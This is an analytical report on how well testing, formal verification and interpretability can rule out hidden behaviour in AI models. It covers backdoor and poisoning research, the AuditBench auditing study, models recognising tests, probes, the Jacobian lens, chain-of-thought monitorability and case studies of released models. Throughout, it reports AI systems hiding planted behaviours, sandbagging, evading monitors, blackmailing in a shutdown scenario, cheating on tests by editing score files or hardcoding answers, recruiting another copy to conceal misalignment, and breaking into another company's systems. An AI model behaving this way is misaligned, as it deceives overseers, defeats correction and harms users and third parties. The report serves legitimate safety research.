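For one of the competition's benchmarks, which deals partly with harmful advice from medical chatbots, researchers tried to make such a condition exact. They took sentences that people had sorted into two classes and used a separate language model to turn each sentence into a point described by 30 numbers. They then generated variants with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained them all. Each tool had to prove that a small network puts every point in the box into the right class. The two best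 tools each proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

Such a proof is valid, but it covers only the small network and the box. It doesn't show that the box contains every way of expressing the same request, that the language model placed the sentences sensibly, or that people sorted them correctly. Some of the counterexamples may be points that match no sentence.

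A developer could instead define "harmful" as whatever a trained classifier rejects. A tool could then, in principle, prove that the chatbot never produces an answer the classifier would reject. But if the classifier wrongly accepts a recipe for a nerve agent, the chatbot could still produce that recipe despite the proof.

### Rice's theorem and ordinary programs

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem as the reason that nobody can verify AI systems. Under this result from 1953, no single procedure can take any program whatsoever and always decide correctly whether it behaves in a given way, such as ever printing a customer's password. (The theorem exempts trivial properties, which either all programs have or none do.)

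But this limit also applies to payroll software and web browsers, so it can't be what sets learned models apart. In one respect, it restricts learned models less. A network of fixed size that accepts inputs of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs, so trying all of them would settle any question about its outputs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out, although there are too many inputs to try in practice. The theorem becomes relevant again if the model can run code and store its results without limit, because the whole system is then a general-purpose computer.

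Rice's theorem is about all programs, so it doesn't stop engineers from proving things about the one they are writing. They can choose a design that makes the proof manageable. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. They avoided features of C that would have complicated the proof. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, and under those assumptions it covered every possible input.

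Developers of learned models have less control of this kind. They can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but its performance may suffer. Six of the competition's networks were trained this way. The two that had to tolerate the largest changes to an image chose the right one of ten categories for only about 57% of photos, while ordinary networks score well above 90% on the same set. The winning tool could prove that the answer was right and stable for about 35% of the photos.

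### Why a hidden property can look like an absent one

The statistics above assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that tends to sabotage the code it writes for customers, but recognises tests and behaves well in them, could have the same test record as a model with no such tendency. No analysis of those records could then tell the two models apart. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) concludes that test performance cannot put an upper limit on a hidden property of this kind.

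Bayes' rule makes the argument exact:

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(clean record if the model hides it) / P(clean record if the model lacks it)

If a model that lacks a tendency and a model that hides it are both certain to pass a set of tests, passing doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose a reviewer starts with an 88% chance that the model lacks the tendency, a 10% chance that it has the tendency and will show it in tests, and a 2% chance that it has the tendency and will hide it. A clean record rules out the second possibility and leaves the other two at 88 to 2, so the chance of a hidden tendency rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. The tests were still worth running, because they cut the overall chance that the model has the tendency from 12% to 2.2%, but more tests of the same sort can't lower it further.

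This argument depends on the model being very good at hiding. If it slips up in one test out of every thousand, 10,000 tests will almost certainly expose it. The argument also assumes that the model can distinguish tests from use. If a tester could make the two look identical, a model that behaved well in tests would have to behave just as well in the same situations after release. Testers can get close to this for everyday coding requests by replaying real ones. It's much harder for rare situations, such as a chance for the model to switch off its own monitoring, because nobody wants to create a real one for a test.

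The argument therefore mostly affects claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objective or no tendency to deceive. It also affects claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, since the model might do badly on tests on purpose. Seth and Sankarapu complain that governance rules increasingly call for evidence of absence.

The argument doesn't affect claims that a capability is present. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it can break into computers, whatever it does in other tests. The argument also doesn't affect ordinary error rates. The 3/n bound holds for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans, provided the test scans are representative and the program treats them like any other scans. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence for bias, robustness and the presence of a capability. For the absence of hidden objectives and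 deception, they want evidence from inside the model, though they concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to supply it alone.

### Inspecting a model for hidden behaviour

Two models with the same test record but different tendencies must differ somewhere in their weights, so a reviewer who can inspect the weights has more evidence than one who can only run tests. But inspection has limits too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can hide a behaviour in certain models so well that no efficient method (one whose running time stays manageable as the model grows) will detect it, even with full access to the weights and training data. The models in the full-access proof are far simpler than a chatbot.

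*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) showed that this kind of hiding is impossible when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels on its training data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that certain inputs, called triggers, set off. To install one through labels, the attacker relies on training to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If training can teach the model that rule, a defender with full access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by the same procedure.

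Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With an easy secret rule and 10,000 triggers, the models learned to separate triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. With a rule chosen to be hard to learn, both the models and the reconstructions stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing.

This is more useful to a company worried that outsiders have tampered with its training data than to a reviewer who doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor. The defender starts with examples of triggers, and Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that one exists. Kaneko also tried collecting the examples with an existing search tool, which worked well for simple rules but mostly failed when a trigger had to contain ten separate strings of text. The search also used the unwanted output,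 which a reviewer usually wouldn't know in advance.

Kaneko's result doesn't cover other ways of installing a backdoor, such as editing the weights directly or tampering with the randomness used in training. An outsider who slips examples into a data set generally can't do either, but the developer can. The result therefore helps a regulator more when an outsider attacks an honest developer than when the developer is dishonest.

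### Worst cases and typical models

Katz and colleagues proved that some networks are extremely hard to verify, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone can build a model whose hidden behaviour is practically impossible to detect. Neither result shows that a model trained in the usual way, by people who aren't trying to hide anything, is this hard to check.

NP-completeness does not rule out checking real networks, because problems that are hard in the worst case are often manageable in practice. Delivery companies plan routes every day, even though finding the best route is also hard in the worst case. The verification competition included 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, using a technique inspired by the one in Katz's paper. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100.

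There also doesn't seem to be a theorem showing that typical large language models are easy to check, and success on small networks is weak evidence about networks a million times larger. Sometimes the worst case is the relevant one, because people who try to get around safeguards look for it.

Development can also make a model atypical without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer tests a model, retrains it whenever a test reveals a problem, and stops when the tests find no more. Some of the retraining will remove the problems, but some may only change them so that these tests no longer reveal them. The final model may then have faults that are harder to find than those of a model picked at random. How much this matters probably depends on the training method and on whether the developer reserves some tests for a final check.

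Researchers can get some evidence by planting a behaviour in a model and measuring how often other people find it, but a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident.

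## Experiments on finding hidden behaviour and reading a model's internals

Until recently, researchers used only a handful of models to test whether somebody else could find a behaviour they had planted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with planted behaviours, enough to compare different ways of searching.

### AuditBench

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, to each show one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, some of the models give only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treat everybody else normally.

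Each behaviour has four versions, because how a behaviour is trained into a model may affect how easy it is to find. For two versions, the researchers trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. For the other two, they used 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the search too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to admit it. They trained one model in each pair on conversations with the admissions edited out. Training for the other also penalised the original admissions, which reduced admissions further.

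The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and, in most runs, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (pieces of words), it had to submit ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648.

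| Tool added to plain chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Three simple black-box tools, one at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| The same three, with a helper model writing the prompts | 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% |
| "Honesty steering", a white-box tool that shifts internal signals | 22.3% |

The three black-box tools let the investigator write the opening words of the target's answer, have the target write the user's next message, or have the target continue plain text outside any conversation. The tools made almost no difference until a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results together. Continuing plain text then did best, at 58.0%.

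The five white-box tools, which read or alter the target's internal signals, helped only on the easiest targets. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers had tuned their tools on a dozen models that included six of the 14 in that group. On conversation-trained models with weaker concealment, success was around 34% with or without the tools. Against stronger concealment, the tools lowered success by an average of 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

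Conversation-trained models with stronger concealment were the hardest to audit. The tools' average success rate was 22.2%, and none beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. But the best black-box tool found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on document-trained models, perhaps because continuing a text is close to how those models learned the behaviour. A behaviour learned another way might be harder to find with this tool.

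These rates determine how reassuring an unsuccessful search should be. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a reviewer starts with a 12% chance that a model has a hidden tendency, and that she can reliably check each guess. If an audit that finds 58% of such tendencies turns up nothing, the chance falls to 5.4%. If the audit finds only 22.2% of them, the chance falls to 9.6%, a drop too small to justify much effort.

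A regulator shouldn't assume that either rate holds for a real model, though. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a behaviour that emerges gradually in ordinary training, which would make their targets unrealistically easy. But a stronger investigator with better tools might find more. The main results come from one base model, which had quirks of its own, so a guess could correctly describe one of those quirks and still count as wrong. A language model also scored the guesses, and any consistent mistake it made would affect every rate in the table.

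The experiment also can't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model, since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour. That rate matters in practice because an investigator that always submits ten guesses will make many false accusations, and somebody has to spend time ruling them out.

### From a clue to the right answer

Some of the tools found good evidence that the investigator then wasted. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

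One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With the addition of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal signals into labelled parts, it succeeded in 8. The labels concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Two of the black-box tools with a helper did better, at 15 of 16.

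Another model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. The same kind of tool picked out signals about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint. But the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for this kind of cheating. It had similar trouble with evidence in plain English. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation, and the investigator attributed this to sycophancy.

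Investigators also neglected tools or relied on them too much. In two thirds of the runs where the simple text-continuation tool was available, the investigator never used it. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as those with chat alone. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the investigator followed false leads.

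Better investigators may close some of this gap, since the clues were there. In the meantime, a rule requiring developers to run a particular tool would be hard to justify unless somebody has measured how well people or models perform with it.

In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams of human investigators found a hidden objective in a model. Seth and Sankarapu treat this as a success for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team that was denied the data. But the teams with the tools also had the data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two, and AuditBench is a reason to be careful about crediting the tools.

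### Whether models recognise tests

The models in AuditBench hide a behaviour mainly by denying it. A model could also hide a behaviour by acting well in tests and differently in real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get a task done or to measure the model. Each transcript's score, between 0 and 1, was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

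The researchers summarise the scores with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. OpenAI's models rose from 0.78 to 0.83, for example, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

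Some of this result may come from how the transcripts were collected. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest showed models using tools, mostly to write code. A model that called every chat a test would therefore score about 0.60. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether a transcript was a test, and did not measure how often a model considers this unprompted.

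Most evidence that models recognise tests unprompted comes from what they write while working through a task. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, which saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its scheming tests. They also cite Anthropic's finding that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the trade news site Forkast reports that Apollo found test recognition in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. These three figures do not establish a trend, because the tests differed. They are probably underestimates, since a model can recognise a test without writing about it.

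A model's recognition of a test matters to an approver only if it changes what the model does. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions across 26 tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often included remarks that it might be under test, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested lowered the rate and lack of awareness raised it. They couldn't rule out that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

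Anthropic has tried changing the internal signals instead. In one of its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. With its signals unchanged, the model never attempted blackmail. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the model threatened blackmail some of the time after researchers switched off signals linked to words such as "fake" and "fictional".

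The effect was weaker for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the signals modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic suggested that the model might behave worse in real use than the tests indicated, or that noticing when a situation looks staged might be part of how it spots misuse, including in real requests. If the second explanation is right, suppressing the signals removes a safeguard the model would normally have.

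There is also evidence against test recognition having a large effect on behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise, and another in which recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. So an AUROC of 0.89 doesn't make a model's test results false, but it does mean that a tester can't assume they are relevant to real use. At least one outside evaluator has declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

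### Linear probes

All white-box methods work with activations, the numbers that a network's neurons produce as it processes an input. Unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with each input. A large model produces thousands of them at each layer for each token, and people can't interpret them directly.

A linear probe is a simple formula that looks for one property in these numbers. Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (1, 4) when the model gave honest answers and (5, 2) when it gave deceptive ones. One way to build a probe is to draw the line halfway between the two averages:

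score = 4 × first activation − 2 × second activation − 6

Honest answers average −10 on this score and deceptive ones average 10. A new answer with activations of (4, 3) scores 4, which is closer to the deceptive average, so the probe classifies it as deceptive. Real probes do the same with thousands of activations, and researchers test the probes on examples they did not use to fit the formula.

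Probes can be very accurate. Seth and Sankarapu report a study in which probes distinguished honest from strategically deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

The probe would still raise many false alarms if deception is rare. Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day and one in 10,000 is deceptive. The probe would catch at least 950 of the 1,000 deceptive answers, but it would also flag about 100,000 honest ones, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. A developer could use it to choose answers for a closer look, but not to decide which ones are deceptive.

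A reviewer also needs labelled examples of whatever she wants to detect, and she can't collect them for a behaviour that nobody has thought of. If she suspects lying, she can collect examples of lies, but she can't be sure that a probe fitted to staged lies will recognise other kinds.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are meant for the case where the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. They address a problem that researchers call superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations as a mixture of a few ingredients from a long list:

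activations ≈ 3.1 × ingredient 207 + 1.4 × ingredient 8,512 + …

Its training penalises error in reconstructing the original activations and the use of too many ingredients, known as features, at once. Features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. People or language models name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In the sceptical model from AuditBench, for example, some features responded to texts about AI governance.

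The names given to a sparse autoencoder's features can be wrong, because somebody has to infer them from examples, and the autoencoder's reconstruction omits some of the activations. According to Seth and Sankarapu, several studies found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one found that they did worse than random baselines. In AuditBench, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, despite their success with the sceptical model.

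Partly because of such results, researchers at Google DeepMind shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to building simpler tools for specific tasks. Seth and Sankarapu call this a "pragmatic turn" and name Anthropic as the main exception. The change seems reasonable for monitoring known problems, since a probe takes little compute and researchers can measure its errors. But it makes interpretability less likely to give approvers the account of the whole model that they lack and would need to rule out unknown problems.

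### Tracing a computation

A probe or a feature may show that some information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the internal signal that carries the information and see what happens to the output.

In a simple example from Anthropic, the company's model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" isn't in the prompt or the answer, but a signal linked to it appears partway through the processing. If researchers replace that signal with the one for "ant", the model outputs 6. This is good evidence that the model identifies the animal before it produces the number of legs.

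Researchers can combine many such steps into a diagram of how a model reached one answer. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and they were slow to interpret. Even a successful diagram explains only one answer, so covering all the prompts that customers might send would require a different kind of result.

### The Jacobian lens

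In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a faster way to read some of these intermediate steps. The method, called the Jacobian lens, finds the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. It works like this:

1. The researchers take a prompt and calculate how a tiny change to the activations at one layer, h, would change the activations at the final layer.
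2. They average this over many positions in 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt.
3. To read a new set of activations, they multiply it by J, which estimates its usual effect on the final layer.
4. They then apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and list the highest-scoring tokens.

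In rough terms:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h)

token scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here norm is a rescaling step and W is the model's own table for converting activations into token scores. The output is a ranked list of tokens that anybody can read. For example, when the model processes code with a bug, the list includes "ERROR".

Anthropic used the lens on scenarios from its audits. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values. In another model, which researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests. The lens showed no such words in an unmodified model.

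The lens can read only a small part of the model's activations. Typically about 25 of its word-linked signals were active at once, and after a correction for chance they accounted for no more than 10% of the variation in activations. The readable part matters more for some tasks than for others, so the 10% figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the lens explains. When the researchers removed the most active contents of the readable part, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

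The lens therefore has a fair chance of showing some of a harmful plan that takes several steps of reasoning, but it may miss a harmful habit. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the signal for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French but continued the passage in good Spanish. The model is so well practised at continuing text that it doesn't need that signal to do so, and the paper accepts that a well-practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the part the lens can read in the same way.

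The standard form of the lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Hugging Face's *J-Space* provides a useful check by reproducing a small example on an open model, but the audit results come from the company that built both the lens and the models. A blind comparison in the style of AuditBench would be more convincing.

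### Monitoring written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor models through this "chain of thought", usually by having a second model read it and flag anything suspicious. Reading it requires no special tools and, unlike activations, it is already in words. It has probably been the most useful evidence about why a model did something.

But a model's reasoning can leave out what led to its answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes completed certain sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. The model's system card calls the decline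 in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors. They show that the model can do this, but give little evidence of how often it would do so unasked. OpenAI also found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, clean written reasoning is now weaker evidence than it was for the previous model. OpenAI itself says that the results underline the need for ways of auditing alignment beyond the chain of thought.

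Monitoring the model's actions may make up for some of the loss. Forkast reports that monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol. That should help after release or during internal use, when there are actions to monitor. It helps less with approval, because monitoring can't cover situations that haven't happened yet.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes metagaming from oversight gaming. Metagaming is a model's reasoning about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It becomes oversight gaming only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation was meant to measure. OpenAI can count only the cases that the model writes down, so both counts become less reliable if the written reasoning becomes less revealing.

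### Is the evidence getting better or worse?

OpenAI thinks GPT-6 Astra is its most aligned model so far. *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, based partly on an earlier security incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also got about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Together with the Jacobian lens and very accurate probes, these results suggest that models are improving and that researchers are getting better at examining them.

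Even if these numbers are accurate, fewer flags could mean either that the model behaves better or that it has become better at avoiding them. The flags can't fully distinguish these explanations, because Astra writes less that is incriminating and can evade some monitors when told to. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the apparent improvements in alignment may be warning signs, and that OpenAI has not justified its confidence about hidden messages.

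The drop from 48% to zero is harder to dismiss because it concerns the model's actions and not just what it wrote, but it applies to only one kind of situation. OpenAI later cautioned, in a note added to the system card, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring and that the model may recognise when it is being tested.

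On balance, the experiments support the optimists' view that these tools can find problems and the sceptics' doubt that they can rule problems out. Developers should use all of the tools, since each has revealed something that ordinary conversation did not. But the tools have done worst on the hardest targets, and a dangerous model might well be a hard target. A law requiring evidence from models' internals would give regulators more evidence of problems, but at present it would not give them much more reason to trust a report that finds none.

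### What would be enough to approve a model

Success on a much harder version of AuditBench could change this. One team would use methods unknown to the auditors to plant behaviours in models close in size to the one awaiting approval, and would mix in models with nothing planted. Some of the behaviours should appear only when the model isn't being tested. The auditors would have to commit to their methods in advance, then say whether each model has a hidden behaviour and, if so, what it is.

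If auditors found the behaviour in all 59 of 59 models that had it, the 95% upper confidence bound on their miss rate would be about 5%. They would also need to clear nearly all of the harmless models, because an auditor could avoid misses by flagging every model. With a 5% miss rate, an audit that found nothing would lower the earlier reviewer's estimate of the chance of a hidden tendency from 12% to about 0.7%. She might accept that risk for a tendency to flatter people, but not for a tendency to sabotage security software.

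The auditors should also have to make predictions. If they claim that a certain signal causes a model to refuse dangerous requests, they should be able to say in advance which unfamiliar requests it will refuse, and how the refusals will change when somebody turns the signal down. If the model still refuses for reasons they didn't predict, they have found only part of the explanation.

Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about whether planted behaviours resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training. Developers could reduce that doubt using models they already have. When a fault comes to light in a released model, they could give the pre-release version to auditors who haven't heard about the fault and see whether the auditors find it. After a few years of doing this routinely, a developer would have a record of how often its auditors catch real problems.

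## What pre-release testing caught and missed in real models

Until somebody keeps such a record, the nearest substitute is a handful of models whose test results and later behaviour are both partly public. The five cases below, like case reports in medicine, describe individual examples closely but were not chosen at random. All five involve OpenAI, so they are a poor guide to how other developers test.

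| Case | Results before release | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores, but some testers felt uneasy | The model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Outside evaluators got no usable measurement of its abilities | OpenAI released it | The evaluators' own report |
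| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Two sets of tests disagreed about whether it stays within its limits | OpenAI released it with extra safeguards | OpenAI's system card, then a British government report |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Worse than its predecessor on two safety tests | OpenAI cancelled the release | A newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed |
| Agents under test, July 2026 | The tests were still running | The agents broke into another company's systems | The other company disclosed the breach |

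### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began sending users an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came first:

- Automated evaluations used fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality.
- Experienced staff talked with the model at length. The company informally calls these sessions "vibe checks".
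- Safety evaluations looked mostly at whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model. A bad result could block a launch, whereas results on hallucination and deception mostly served to track progress.
- In an A/B test, a small number of real users got the new version, and OpenAI studied their ratings and how they used it.

The automated scores were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some staff said the model felt slightly off, but none flagged sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. None of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the staff's unease, but decided to launch.

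The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

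The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the trial over the testers' impressions. OpenAI largely agrees, and has promised that such impressions can block a launch in future. This seems sensible, but the mistake is easier to see in hindsight. If testers feel slightly uneasy about half of all updates, and most of those turn out fine, their unease is weak evidence that any particular update is bad. Nobody has published how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine.

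The trial is the more instructive failure because it used real requests from real users, which avoided the sampling problem that makes most chatbot tests hard to interpret. But OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Running the trial with many more users would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before release, so the inability to understand large models mostly does not explain why it missed the fault. Its published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, and it added such tests to its launch process afterwards. The episode is better evidence that nobody could predict the effect of a change to the model. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and each had looked beneficial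 on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An engineer can trace how several changes to a payroll program interact, but OpenAI had to guess after the event, and wrote only that each change "may have" played a part.

Researchers call the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in real use the evaluation gap. Part of it comes from choosing the wrong tests, which can happen even in a laboratory. In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford retrained five language models to sound warmer, then gave them tasks where mistakes matter, such as answering medical questions. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard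 benchmarks stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the retraining had changed only the models' tone.

### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers of GPT-5.6 Sol knew what they wanted to measure, but the model's behaviour during the test spoiled the measurement.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, expresses a model's ability as a "50% time horizon". This is the length of software task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the estimated time a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, such as extracting the expected answer from hidden files.

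The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks of equal length, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is shorter than these tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the four cheating attempts are excluded, the model has solved three out of six, which puts the horizon at exactly this length, but on less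 evidence. Sol's middle interval is so wide partly because excluding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks.

None of these rules suits every purpose. A customer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. But a model that finds a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly, so the usual rule can understate what it can do. Someone worried about a model that ignores instructions might count cheating as a skill in its own right, although finding a bug in a test is a different skill from finishing a week of programming.

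METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9, placed Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it depends on an expectation about what the next model should look like. Such reasoning is weakest when a model departs from the trend, which is also when a measurement would be most useful.

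Models also cheat on tests other than METR's. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities in a post of July 21, 2026. Bengio and colleagues had already listed the exploitation of loopholes as one reason reliable testing before release has become harder.

METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved. While monitoring the model inside the company, OpenAI had found and shared incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

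METR is concerned that training may remove the signs of a bad tendency but not the tendency itself. It wrote that a traditional evaluation before release can't rule this out, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Two results on GPT-6 Astra

Pre-release testing worked well for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. After more tests, the company concluded that Astra met the "critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before releasing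 the model on September 3.

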